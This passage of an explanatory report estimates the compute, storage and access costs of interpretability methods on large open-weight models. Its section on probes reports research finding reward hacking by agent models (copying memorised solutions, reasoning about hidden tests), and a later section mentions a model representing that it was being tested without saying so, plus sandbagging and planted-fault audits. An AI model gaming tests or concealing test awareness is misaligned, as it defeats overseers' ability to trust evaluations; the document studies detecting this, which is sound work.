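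Any budget based on these prices could soon be out of date. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, when GPUs for rent at short notice had sold out. By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply.

### Lower precision

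Quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, reduces the number of GPUs a model needs. At 8 bits, Llama 3.1 405B takes 405 gigabytes and fits on eight H100s. At 4 bits, it takes about 203 gigabytes and fits on four, with some room for the cache.

The drawback is rounding error. Four bits can represent only 16 values. MXFP4, the format Kimi K3 uses, stores each weight as one of these values multiplied by a scale shared with neighbouring weights. The largest values are 3, 4 and 6, so a weight of 4.9 times the scale becomes 4, an error of 18%. Many of these errors cancel out when the model adds thousands of products. The remaining error slightly changes the activations, which later layers then use as input.

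How much this matters depends on what the developer released. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 with the rounding in place from the start of fine-tuning, and Runpod says no 16-bit version exists. Researchers who run the 4-bit files are therefore studying the same model everyone else uses.

A researcher who compresses Llama 3.1 405B to 4 bits per weight is studying an altered copy of the model. Its answers may hardly change, but a faint signal in the activations could shift or disappear, and a probe trained on the copy may work less well on the original. To check for this, the researcher can rent enough GPUs to run the 16-bit model for an hour or two, run the same few thousand tokens through both versions, and compare the activations.

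### Getting activations out of fast software

Researchers usually record activations with a hook, a function they attach to a chosen point in the model. Whenever the computation reaches that point, the software passes the activations there to the function, which can copy or replace them. This takes a few lines in ordinary research code.

It is much harder in the programs that run large models quickly, such as vLLM and its competitor SGLang. Their developers designed them to serve many users at once, and several of the techniques that make them fast get in the way of hooks:

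- **Fused operations.** Moving numbers in and out of GPU memory takes time, so the software merges several steps into one. The values between those steps never reach the memory from which a hook could copy them.
- **Splitting layers across GPUs.** When a model is too large for one GPU, each GPU holds a slice of every layer and computes part of the result. A hook in the wrong place captures only a fragment.
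- **Batching.** The software joins tokens from unrelated requests into one long list and cuts long texts into pieces. Someone has to work out afterwards which activations belong to which text.
- **Recorded instructions.** To save time, the software can record a sequence of GPU instructions and replay it. Ordinary hooks do not run during the replay.

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains how the interpretability company dealt with these problems in Kimi K2 Thinking, another trillion-parameter model. Goodfire wanted to train a sparse autoencoder on activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens, roughly half of English Wikipedia. At 100 tokens per second, Goodfire's figure for unoptimised speed, collecting them would have taken about a year.

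Its engineers modified SGLang to copy the activations right after the eight GPUs combine their partial results. Every GPU then has the complete list, so nothing needs to be reassembled. The software first copies the activations quickly to a reserved area of GPU memory. A separate process moves them to the server's ordinary memory while the model processes the next batch. Another process sorts them by text, compresses them and writes them to disk.

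Goodfire also saved time by running the model on existing text, whose tokens it can process together, rather than having it generate new text one token at a time. The researchers generated any answers they wanted to include beforehand and fed them back in as finished text. Each eight-GPU server processed 14,000 tokens per second this way, and ten servers finished the job in six hours.

Researchers can now do some of this without modifying the software themselves. In March 2026, *vLLM Hook v1* still said that vLLM offered no access to important internal states, and presented a plug-in that could read and change them. Version 0.18 of vLLM has a built-in feature that saves the output of chosen layers. Schmitt-Ulms explains in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that the developers added it for a commercial purpose. Companies speed up a large model by having a small one draft the next few tokens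 for it to check, and the small model drafts better if it has learned from the large one's activations.

The built-in feature can't change activations, and it saves them only for the prompt. A researcher who wants activations for the model's reply has to submit that reply as part of a new prompt. The first version also paused the model while writing activations to disk.

### How much speed hooks cost

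Recording activations slows a model down only slightly if the software is well designed. *vLLM-Lens* reports a test in which OPT-30B, an older model from Meta, answered 1,000 prompts while the tool saved one layer's output for every token. This took about 20% longer than running vLLM without recording.

The choice of software affects speed more. In the same test, *vLLM-Lens* was 8 times as fast as hooks in Transformers, the library that most researchers use, and 45 times as fast as TransformerLens, a popular interpretability library. It was also 11 times as fast as the version of NNsight that runs on vLLM. The developers ran these tests on the cluster they had tuned *vLLM-Lens* for, and they expect an updated NNsight to close most of the gap. In a provisional test, the update matched *vLLM-Lens* on one GPU and took 1.9 times as long on four.

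The developers also used the tool to test three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations with Kimi K2.5. The test took less than four and a half minutes on 16 H100s, or about $3 of GPU time at October's lower price, not counting the time to load the model.

*vLLM-Lens* is fast partly because it reads and changes only the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. NNsight and TransformerLens can also access values inside the layers. A researcher who wants to know which earlier tokens an attention head draws on may therefore need a slower tool or new hooks.

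Without such tools, the work can be slow. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) ran its larger open-weight models on three H100s and recorded activations as the models generated answers. Saving the activations slowed generation substantially, and the work took between several weeks and several months. Three H100s cost about $5,900 a month at $2.74 per GPU-hour.

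### What gradients add

The backward run that produces a gradient needs many of the values from inside each layer. In Llama 3.1 405B, that is roughly 260,000 numbers per layer for every token, mostly because the feed-forward block expands the list to 53,248 numbers and holds several versions of it. Across 126 layers, this adds up to about 65 megabytes per token, so the 318 gigabytes left over on a server of eight H200s would run out at just under 5,000 tokens.

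Researchers can reduce this to about 4 megabytes per token by keeping only the input to each layer and recomputing the rest during the backward pass. The recomputation takes roughly as much compute as one more forward pass.

The backward run takes about as much computation as the forward run if the researcher wants gradients only for the activations. Changing the weights takes far more memory. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter to store the weights, their gradients and the running averages it keeps, or 6.5 terabytes for Llama 3.1 405B. Eleven servers with eight H100s each would hold that. Fine-tuning methods that train only a small set of added weights need much less memory.

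Programs like vLLM and SGLang only run models forwards, so researchers who need gradients usually have to use slower software. Gradients are also harder to calculate when a model runs at low precision. Kimi K3 rounds its activations to 8 bits, and a tiny change to a number usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the exact gradient is zero. Researchers have to calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding, which gives an approximate answer.

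### How much space activations take

The storage that a set of activations needs follows from four numbers:

storage = width × bytes per number × layers × tokens

For each token, one layer of Llama 3.1 405B outputs 16,384 numbers, which take up 32,768 bytes at 16 bits each. Storing one layer's output for a billion tokens therefore takes about 33 terabytes. Storing the output of all 126 layers takes about 4,100 terabytes, roughly five thousand times as much as the model's weights.

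The computation is also easy to estimate. Each parameter a token uses takes part in about one multiplication and one addition:

operations = 2 × parameters used per token × tokens

For a billion tokens, that comes to 8.1 × 10²⁰ operations. The formula leaves out the part of the attention computation that grows with the length of the text. An H100 can perform at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16 bits. If the GPUs average 40% of that, the run takes about 570 H100-hours.

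| | Llama 3.1 405B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 405 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | 405 billion | 104 billion |
| Memory for the weights as released | 810 GB | 1,561 GB |
| One layer's activations, 1 billion tokens | 33 TB | 14 TB |
| All layers' activations, 1 billion tokens | 4.1 PB | 1.3 PB |
| Operations, 1 billion tokens | 8.1 × 10²⁰ | 2.1 × 10²⁰ |

Kimi K3 needs almost twice as much memory as Llama to start. Once running, it uses about a quarter as much computation per token as Llama, and its activations take up less than half the space because the model is narrower and has fewer layers.

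The 40% assumption may be optimistic. Goodfire's 14,000 tokens per second is about 11% of the GPUs' peak speed if they were H100s or H200s, which are equally fast at this kind of arithmetic. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to run efficiently, so a dense model like Llama might do better. At 11%, the Llama run would take about 2,000 H100-hours.

### When to store and when to recompute

At October's completed-rental price of $2.74 an hour, 570 H100-hours cost about $1,560. They cost $2,010 at the median advertised rate and $3,400 at Amazon's. At Goodfire's level of efficiency, the run would cost about $5,500 even at the lowest price.

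Large cloud providers have long charged around $20 per terabyte per month for ordinary storage, though SemiAnalysis reports that demand from AI companies has pushed up the price of memory chips, including those in solid-state drives. At $20, one layer of Llama activations costs about $660 a month to store. All 126 layers cost about $83,000 a month, so after 14 hours a researcher would have spent more on storing them than on computing them.

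Suppose a researcher needs the same activations several times. Storing them is cheaper than recomputing them if:

(number of uses − 1) × cost of one run > monthly storage cost × months

Storing one layer's activations for three months becomes cheaper than rerunning the model at the third use. For all 126 layers, storage becomes cheaper at about 160 uses, or 46 if each run costs $5,500. Few projects would use the activations even 46 times, so storing them for every layer of a large model rarely makes sense.

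For small models, recomputing activations is cheaper than storing them, even for a single layer. Running a billion tokens through Llama 3.1 8B takes about 11 H100-hours, or $31, while storing one layer's activations costs about $160 a month. Storing them for three months is cheaper only if they are used at least 17 times. Storage becomes relatively cheaper as models get larger, because computation grows roughly with the square of a model's width, while the size of each layer's output grows only in proportion to it.

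Storage speed matters as well as price. At one gigabyte per second, reading back 33 terabytes takes nine hours, and reading back 4.1 petabytes takes 48 days. Writing can also be a bottleneck. One of Goodfire's servers produced about 200 megabytes of activations per second from one layer. Recording all 61 layers would have produced about 12 gigabytes per second, more than most single drives can write.

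### Ways to store less

The simplest way to reduce storage is to save fewer layers. Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection probes got nearly all their benefit from one hidden layer, and Goodfire trained its sparse autoencoder on one. Researchers can choose the right layer by running a small pilot that saves every layer. For 100,000 tokens, the activations from all 126 layers of Llama take up about 410 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary drive.

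Researchers can also save activations for fewer tokens. A probe that judges whole documents may need only the activations at the last token or the average over all tokens. With documents of 1,000 tokens, this reduces the storage for one layer from 33 terabytes to 33 gigabytes. However, the average doesn't show where in the document something happened, and it is little use for training a sparse autoencoder, which has to learn from individual tokens. A random sample of tokens is better for that, because neighbouring tokens in the same document tend to have similar activations.

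Compression helps less. It reduced the activations for Goodfire's 3 billion tokens from 43 terabytes at 16 bits to about 33. Rounding the activations to 8 bits would halve the space, but it carries the same risk of losing faint signals as rounding the weights.

Researchers can sometimes analyze activations during the run and save only the results. The software in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the logit lens to chosen layers of a model split across several GPUs, then keeps only the most likely tokens and their probabilities. Saving ten candidates per token would take about 80 bytes in a compact format, compared with 32,768 bytes for the token's activations at one Llama layer. But researchers who later want a different analysis have to run the model again.

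The remaining option is to store nothing and feed the activations straight into whatever the researcher is training. Schmitt-Ulms calls this online training, as opposed to offline training, which saves the activations to disk first. The large model has to stay loaded throughout training and produce activations at the rate the training uses them, or one set of expensive GPUs sits idle. Each new attempt also requires running the large model again. Ten attempts in a row with Llama 3.1 405B, at a billion tokens each, would cost about $15,600 in forward runs alone. Training ten versions at the same time on the same activations would require only one forward run over the billion tokens.

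## How much do the main interpretability methods cost?

An H100 that rents for $2.74 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed performs about 5.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar. Dividing the number of operations a method needs by that figure gives its rough computing cost. Finding one known property in a large model takes a few dollars of computing, while building a large dictionary of features for a single layer can take more than $100,000. At the efficiency Goodfire reached with Kimi K2 Thinking, these costs would be about three and a half times as high.

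### Probes and difference-in-means directions

The cheapest way to detect a property is to look for a single direction in the activations. The simplest direction is the average activations for texts with the property minus the average for texts without it. Heidari and colleagues used this method to look for test awareness. To score a new token, the researcher multiplies each of its activations by the matching number in the direction and adds up the products. A trained probe uses the same examples to find a better direction and costs barely more. Both methods require labelled examples and permission to read activations from one layer.

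Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) applies the method to three of the most capable open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of the models' attempts at three common tests of AI agents. Some models copied solutions from memory after Goodfire told them to solve the problem themselves, and others reasoned about hidden tests. The high rates may partly reflect a broad definition of reward hacking, since a model can think about hidden tests without cheating on them.

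Goodfire found the direction using simple synthetic code examples, which are much cheaper to produce than labelled transcripts of agents at work. To see what it represented, the team looked for the internet texts that activated it most strongly. One was about manufacturers who build computers to do well on speed tests, and another was about an image-translation program that hid information it would need later. The resulting probes caught reward hacking that a language model missed when monitoring the chain of thought, and they worked on data well beyond their training examples. But the internet texts only describe cheating, so the direction may also activate when a model discusses cheating without doing it.

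The usual alternative to a probe is to have a second language model judge the transcripts, which Goodfire calls slow and prohibitively expensive. Each layer of Kimi K3 outputs 7,168 numbers per token, so a probe needs about 14,000 operations to score one token. A judge the size of Kimi K3 needs 208 billion operations to read the same token, about 15 million times as many. According to the AI podcast Latent Space, probes also respond quickly and don't require hosting a second large model.

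Goodfire mentions an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts to show how much text there is to check. At 2,000 tokens each, the transcripts come to almost a trillion tokens. Running a judge the size of Kimi K3 on all of them would cost about $385,000, and running one a tenth of that size would cost about $38,500. The arithmetic for a probe on the same tokens would cost about three cents.

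Only someone already running the model saves this much, because they get the activations at no extra cost. An outside auditor who receives transcripts has to run all the text through the model again to get its activations, which costs as much as running a judge of the same size and isn't possible if the model is closed.

Finding the direction is cheap for anyone who can run the model. Recording activations for 2,000 texts of 1,000 tokens each costs about $1 in computation with Kimi K3 and $3 with Llama 3.1 405B. In practice, a researcher is more likely to pay for an hour or two of server rental, at $87 an hour for Kimi K3, and will also need time to write and check the examples.

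### Activation patching

Researchers use activation patching to find which parts of a model produce an answer. They choose two prompts of equal length that differ in one detail, such as a landmark in Paris in the first and one in Rome in the second. They run both and record the activations from the first. Then they run the second prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its value from the first run. If the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries some of the information about the city.

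This requires permission to change activations as well as read them. The cost comes from repetition, because each test needs its own run:

runs = 2 + number of components × number of token positions

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each with 128 attention heads, which are the parts of an attention block that gather information separately. Each feed-forward block has 53,248 neurons. For prompts of 20 tokens, the cost depends almost entirely on how finely the researcher divides the model:

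| Component to patch | Runs for one pair of prompts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Output of each layer | 2,522 | $0.08 |
| Each attention head | 322,562 | $10 |
| Each feed-forward neuron | 134 million | $4,200 |

A researcher can cut this cost by about half by starting each run at the layer that changes, since everything before it stays the same. But one pair of prompts is little evidence, and a neuron-level study of a hundred pairs would still cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

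Gradients make the search far cheaper. Let m measure the outcome, such as the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". The effect of replacing an activation a with its value a′ from the other prompt is roughly:

change in m ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

The two forward runs give a and a′ for every component, and one backward run gives all the gradients. These three runs replace 134 million, so the cost falls from $4,200 to a small fraction of a cent.

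The estimate assumes the outcome changes linearly with the activation, so it can be badly wrong for large changes. For example, an attention head that already gives almost all its weight to one token has a gradient close to zero, even if replacing its input completely would make it attend to a different token. Researchers can use the estimate to rank components, then actually patch the top few hundred.

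### Training a sparse autoencoder

To use a probe or activation patching, a researcher has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. From a token's activations x, it computes the strengths f of its features, then a reconstruction x̂:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction for one feature. Training adjusts the two matrices W and the offsets b to reduce the squared difference between x and x̂, usually with a penalty for too many active features.

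The cost of training follows from the size of the two matrices. Each has one number for every combination of feature and activation, so a dictionary has about 2 × width × features parameters. A common rule, which *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) uses to set its budgets, puts training at six operations per parameter per token. Two are for the forward run and four for the backward run and the updates. This gives:

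operations = 12 × width × features × tokens

Dividing this by the operations for collecting the activations, 2 × parameters used per token × tokens, gives:

training ÷ collecting = 6 × width × features ÷ parameters used per token

For Llama 3.1 405B, with a width of 16,384, collecting a billion tokens costs about $1,560. Training on them costs about a quarter as much for a dictionary of a million features and four times as much for sixteen million:

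| Features | Dictionary parameters | Memory for training | Training on 1 billion tokens | Compared with collecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 34 billion | 0.55 TB | $400 | 0.25 |
| 4 million | 137 billion | 2.2 TB | $1,600 | 1.0 |
| 16 million | 550 billion | 8.8 TB | $6,300 | 4.1 |

The largest of these dictionaries has more parameters than Llama and needs about 110 H100s just for memory during training. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion parameters per token, so collecting its activations costs less than collecting Llama's, and about as much as training a dictionary with 2.4 million features.

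With small dictionaries, nearly all the expense comes from running the language model. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that producing activations with Mistral-7B took about 25 times as long as training a new kind of dictionary on them. That test ran the whole model but used only the activations from layer 8. Researchers who need an early or middle layer can avoid much of this expense by stopping the run at that layer.

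With large dictionaries, skipping inactive features saves the most compute. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, wrote GPU code that does this everywhere except in the encoder's forward pass, which has to compute every feature to find the active ones. In theory, this cuts training compute by up to a factor of six. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reduces the compute needed for the forward pass by replacing the large encoder matrix with combinations of smaller ones, usually with little loss of accuracy.

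Bigger dictionaries also need more data. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed before training stops improving grows roughly as the number of features to the power of 0.65. Doubling the features therefore takes about 1.6 times as many tokens and 3.1 times as much computation. Few researchers get the settings right the first time, so the cost of a usable dictionary includes the cost of failed attempts.

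### What published dictionaries required

The first dictionaries for large commercial models date from 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. They found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code, deception and flattery, and showed that changing a feature's strength changed the model's behaviour. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

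Much of the computation for the largest dictionary was wasted because about 65% of its features were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues reduced this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. They started the encoder and decoder with matching directions and added a training term that trains dead features, which increased computation by about 10%.

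The team trained the GPT-4 dictionary on 40 billion tokens and had to split it into 512 parts because it was so large. Even OpenAI lacked the computing power to train it until it stopped improving. To see how much the dictionary missed, the team replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction of them. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% as much computing power.

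OpenAI has not published GPT-4's width, so outsiders can't work out the exact cost. Applying the same recipe to one layer of Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $62,000 for collecting activations and $254,000 for training, not counting failed attempts. If skipping inactive features cut the training cost by the full factor of six, the total would fall from $316,000 to about $105,000.

Google DeepMind's releases cover all layers, but of much smaller models. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries at three places in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and on a few layers of the 27B model. The main release has more than 400 dictionaries, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. There are more than 2,000 if you count versions with different numbers of active features. Training one with 131,000 features took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 tokens on eight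 of Google's TPU chips, so 8 billion tokens would take about a day.

According to Google DeepMind (2024), the whole project used over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, or about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, and a fifth of that would cost roughly $120,000 on rented H100s. The team also saved about 20 pebibytes (22,500 terabytes) of activations, which would cost $450,000 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices.

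Lieberum and colleagues estimated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was at least ten times cheaper than generating them again, but this depends on owning the disks. At the 32-bit precision they used, activations for eight billion tokens from one place in Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 tebibytes, which would cost about $2,200 a month to store in the cloud. Running the model over the same text again would cost about $300. Storing activations also let the team retrain dictionaries with different settings whenever they wanted, and several training jobs could share the data as it was read from disk.

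*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) followed in December 2025. It covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with up to a million features per dictionary. Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. At $20 per terabyte per month, keeping that much data in the cloud would cost $2.2 million a month, so other groups are unlikely to repeat the project in the same way.

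Researchers with modest questions can spend far less. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports about 24 hours of training on a single A100, an older Nvidia GPU. Renting an H100 for the same time would cost $66. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained ten dictionaries for each of several small models, using only five million tokens. The arithmetic for one such dictionary, with 16,384 features for Llama 3.1 8B, costs about 15 cents, including computing the activations. Moving data takes longer than the arithmetic at this size, so real runs cost more.

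Goodfire's work on Kimi K2 Thinking lies between these extremes. Collecting activations for 3 billion tokens took about 480 GPU-hours, or $1,300 at the H100 price. Goodfire trained a dictionary on these activations, then strengthened and weakened the dictionary's features while the model wrote its chain of thought. A company can therefore study one layer of a trillion-parameter model for a few thousand dollars, once its engineers have built the software.

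### Naming the features

Language models now do most of the work of interpreting the numbered directions, or features, in a trained dictionary. McDougall and colleagues show a model some texts that activate a feature and some that don't, and ask it to explain the feature. They then give the model that explanation with a shuffled list of texts, and ask it to pick out the ones that activate the feature. The feature's score is the share the model gets right.

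The cost is easy to calculate:

cost = features × tokens per feature × price per token

Suppose labelling each feature takes 5,000 tokens, most of them example texts, and the labelling model costs $1 per million tokens. Each label then costs half a cent. Labelling a million features costs $5,000, more than ten times as much as training the dictionary on a billion tokens. Labelling sixteen million costs about $84,000.

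Stricter methods of checking a feature's explanation cost more. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". One popular method gives the explanation "the word stop" a high score, even though the feature is inactive in many texts that fit it. A better check is to have a model predict the feature's strength token by token, both in texts where the feature is active and in texts where it is not. Gao and colleagues found this extremely expensive with GPT-4 and used a cheaper word-matching method instead.

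Researchers can avoid most of the cost by labelling only the features active in the texts they are studying. Labelling requires no access to the model itself, so a developer could give an outsider example texts and feature strengths to interpret.

### Transcoders and circuit tracing

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model, but doesn't show how the model computed them. To study the computation, researchers can train a transcoder, which takes the input to a feed-forward block and predicts the block's output using a few active features. If they hold the attention patterns fixed, the effect of one transcoder feature on another is linear. They can then calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the final prediction, and draw the result as a graph.

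Circuit tracing needs a transcoder for every layer, and Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers. Training all 126 transcoders on a billion tokens, with a million features each, costs about $50,000. The researcher must also be able to record the input and output of every feed-forward block.

A cross-layer transcoder handles features that a model spreads over several layers. Each feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. It therefore needs a separate output direction for each of them:

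parameters = width × features × (1 + (layers + 1) / 2)

The formula assumes that the features are spread evenly over the layers. With 10 million features for Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 10.6 trillion parameters, about 26 times as many as the model has. Ordinary training would cost about $122,000 in computation per billion tokens. McDougall and colleagues avoid much of the arithmetic by skipping inactive features, as Gao and colleagues did, but the parameters still have to fit in memory. For Llama, training would need about 170 terabytes of memory, or 2,100 H100s, which together cost $5,800 an hour.

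Gemma Scope 2 includes cross-layer transcoders for only the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the larger models, it offers a cheaper substitute that covers four layers. McDougall and colleagues also cut training time by starting from dictionaries they had already trained on single layers and leaving out features that duplicate ones from earlier layers. On a prompt to complete an abbreviation, the cross-layer version needed fewer features than separate transcoders to account for the same share of the result.

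Once the transcoders exist, tracing is cheap. The researcher runs the model forward on the prompt, then backward once for each feature in the graph. A thousand backward runs on a 20-token prompt cost about three cents. Most of the remaining expense is the researcher's time, spent reading the graph and patching or steering the model to check that the traced route affects the output.

### Explanations in plain language

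A newer method removes the separate labelling step but needs even greater access to the model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to study. The first learns to describe an activation in words, and the second learns to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

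The training doesn't reward the descriptions for being true or readable, yet they became more informative as training went on. Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The team checked these findings with independent methods. On a benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with this tool did better than other agents and could succeed without the training data.

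The cost depends on the size of the model. Training both copies of a model like Llama 3.1 405B in full would take about 13 terabytes of memory, or 22 servers with eight H100s each, which together cost $11,600 a day. The method also has to generate a description for every training example, which is much slower than processing existing text. Because it starts from copies of the model's weights, an outsider could use it on a closed model only if the developer did the training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have published trained versions for several popular open models that others can use.

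### Researchers' time

For probes and patching, people cost more than GPUs. The blue team in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game spent 240 person-hours on five models. At $100 an hour, that is $24,000, enough to pay for thousands of probes. Work on very large models also takes engineers who can modify programs such as SGLang without slowing them down.

AI agents can now take over part of this work. In *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, the host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution says a machine-learning research agent costs $1,000 a month. That is the same as ten hours of a researcher's time at $100 an hour. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, agents ran whole audits thousands of times, which no team of people could afford to do.

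But the researchers had planted the faults those agents were looking for, so they could check what the agents found. When nobody knows whether a model has a fault, someone still has to decide whether an agent's finding is real. Agents have made experiments much cheaper to run, but there is less evidence that they reduce the work of checking results.

### Are dictionaries worth the price?

The auditing experiments give reason to doubt it. Zhong and colleagues found no reliable benefit from sparse autoencoders. In Sheshadri and colleagues' audits, a sparse autoencoder helped expose hostility to AI regulation, but a prompting tool that needed no access to activations did better.

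It is also hard to tell whether a dictionary is any good. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) finds that the usual automatic scores don't distinguish features of a trained model from those of a model with random weights. A high score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model learned. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* finds that a few unusually large activations also distort the results.

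Two dictionaries trained on the same data can also differ if they start from different random values. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) gets much more consistent features by searching for the best combination separately for each example, rather than computing it in one step. This search takes about 69% of the training time, so the method needs more compute than ordinary sparse autoencoders.

Balsam objects to the design of sparse autoencoders, which represent each feature as a single direction even though some concepts seem to need several. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire found that "rabbit" occupies a small space of its own in vision models, with the ears in one part and the face in another. An ordinary sparse autoencoder may split such a concept into many dictionary entries and need examples of each. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* argues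 that learning the whole space at once can take fewer tokens, which would reduce the largest expense for small dictionaries.

Researchers may not need a dictionary if a model's own neurons are understandable. They turned to dictionaries largely because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons mostly don't do this. He estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Gasteiger (2026) listed "clean neurons" first in *Paper Highlights of October 2026*, a monthly selection of AI safety research. In November, Anthropic researchers reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

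Earlier evidence supports this view. Each neuron in a feed-forward block responds to a pattern and then adds its own list of numbers to the token's activations. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these neurons with published dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and finds the neurons almost as easy to interpret.

Neurons are already part of the model, so studying them adds no training cost. Llama 3.1 405B has 6.7 million neurons in its feed-forward blocks, and labelling all of them at half a cent each would cost about $34,000. Neurons are harder to study in Kimi K3 because each expert processes only about one token in 56.

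*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies dictionary features in Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens, and concludes that they reflect something real in the model. A common complaint about dictionaries is that such features are active too often to stand for one clear concept. If the paper is right, Gemma Scope 2 may have lost information, because McDougall and colleagues penalised frequent features until none was active on more than 10% of tokens.

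That study and the one on key-value memories both used Gemma Scope's dictionaries, so neither team had to pay to train its own. This reuse may be the best economic argument for dictionaries, because a $120,000 project that is expensive for one research group is cheap for a field that uses it for years. But a dictionary works only on the model it was trained on and perhaps close relatives, so Gemma Scope becomes less useful as people stop using Gemma 2.

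McDougall and colleagues still want to use dictionaries to debug strange behaviour and trace large circuits, but they are "less excited" about inventing new designs. A probe or a gradient method is better value for auditing one known risk. A dictionary makes more sense when nobody knows what to look for, especially if someone else has already paid for it. Researchers who study the feed-forward blocks should now compare dictionaries with plain neurons before spending the money.

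### Cost and access by method

The computing costs below are for Llama 3.1 405B and leave out salaries, failed attempts and idle GPUs.

| Method | Access needed | Order of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimate of patching | Activations and gradients | Well under a cent per pair of prompts |
| Probe or difference-in-means direction | Activations from one layer | $3 |
| Patching every attention head | Reading and changing activations | $10 per pair of prompts |
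| Sparse autoencoder, 1 million features, 1 billion tokens | Activations from one layer; changing them to test features | $2,000 |
| Labelling 1 million features | Example texts and feature strengths | $5,000 |
| Separate transcoders for all layers, 1 billion tokens | Inputs and outputs of every feed-forward block; gradients for tracing | $50,000 |
| Sparse autoencoder, 16 million features, 40 billion tokens | Activations from one layer; changing them to test features | $105,000 to $316,000 |
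| Cross-layer transcoder, 10 million features | Inputs and outputs of every feed-forward block; gradients for tracing | Up to $122,000 per billion tokens, on about 2,100 GPUs |
| Natural language autoencoder | Activations and two trainable copies of the model | $11,600 per day of training |

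## How far do open-weight releases meet the need?

Researchers can use every method in the table above on a model they have downloaded. With a closed model, they can use only the operations that the developer's interface supports.

### What a download allows

Researchers who download a model have no query limit, and the developer cannot suspend their access. The file also stays the same, whereas a developer can update or withdraw a model offered through an interface at any time. Anyone who doubts a result can download the same file and repeat the experiment.

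Researchers don't need an agreement with the developer to study an open-weight model, so the developer can't review their findings or delay publication. They still have to accept a licence, and licences are becoming less standard. The European Open Source AI Index lists Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0, which allows almost any use, but Mistral wrote its own licence for Large 4.

Auditors can also attack an open-weight model with the same tools as a real attacker, an advantage described in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Sending prompts gives only a lower bound on the harm a model could do, because someone with the weights could retrain it first. Tse, Galeev and colleagues therefore argue that audits of open-weight models need full access to the weights and internal states. Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, produced the framework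 with Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models.

### What a download leaves out

Most developers of open-weight models don't release their training data. The European Open Source AI Index found no information about what data Mistral used to train or fine-tune Large 3. An auditor who finds a bias in such a model can't look up which training documents caused the bias.

Developers also rarely publish checkpoints, the copies of a model that they save during training. Without them, an auditor can study the finished model but cannot find out when a behaviour appeared.

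An open-weight download doesn't include the system prompts, filters and monitoring that a commercial service adds to a model. Sometimes the downloadable model also differs from the one in the service. According to Digital Matters' *Mistral Large 4 vs Kimi K3 vs Qwen3.8* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.8 accepts text, images and video through the company's interface, but the downloadable version accepts only text. An auditor couldn't use the download to study how the service handles video.

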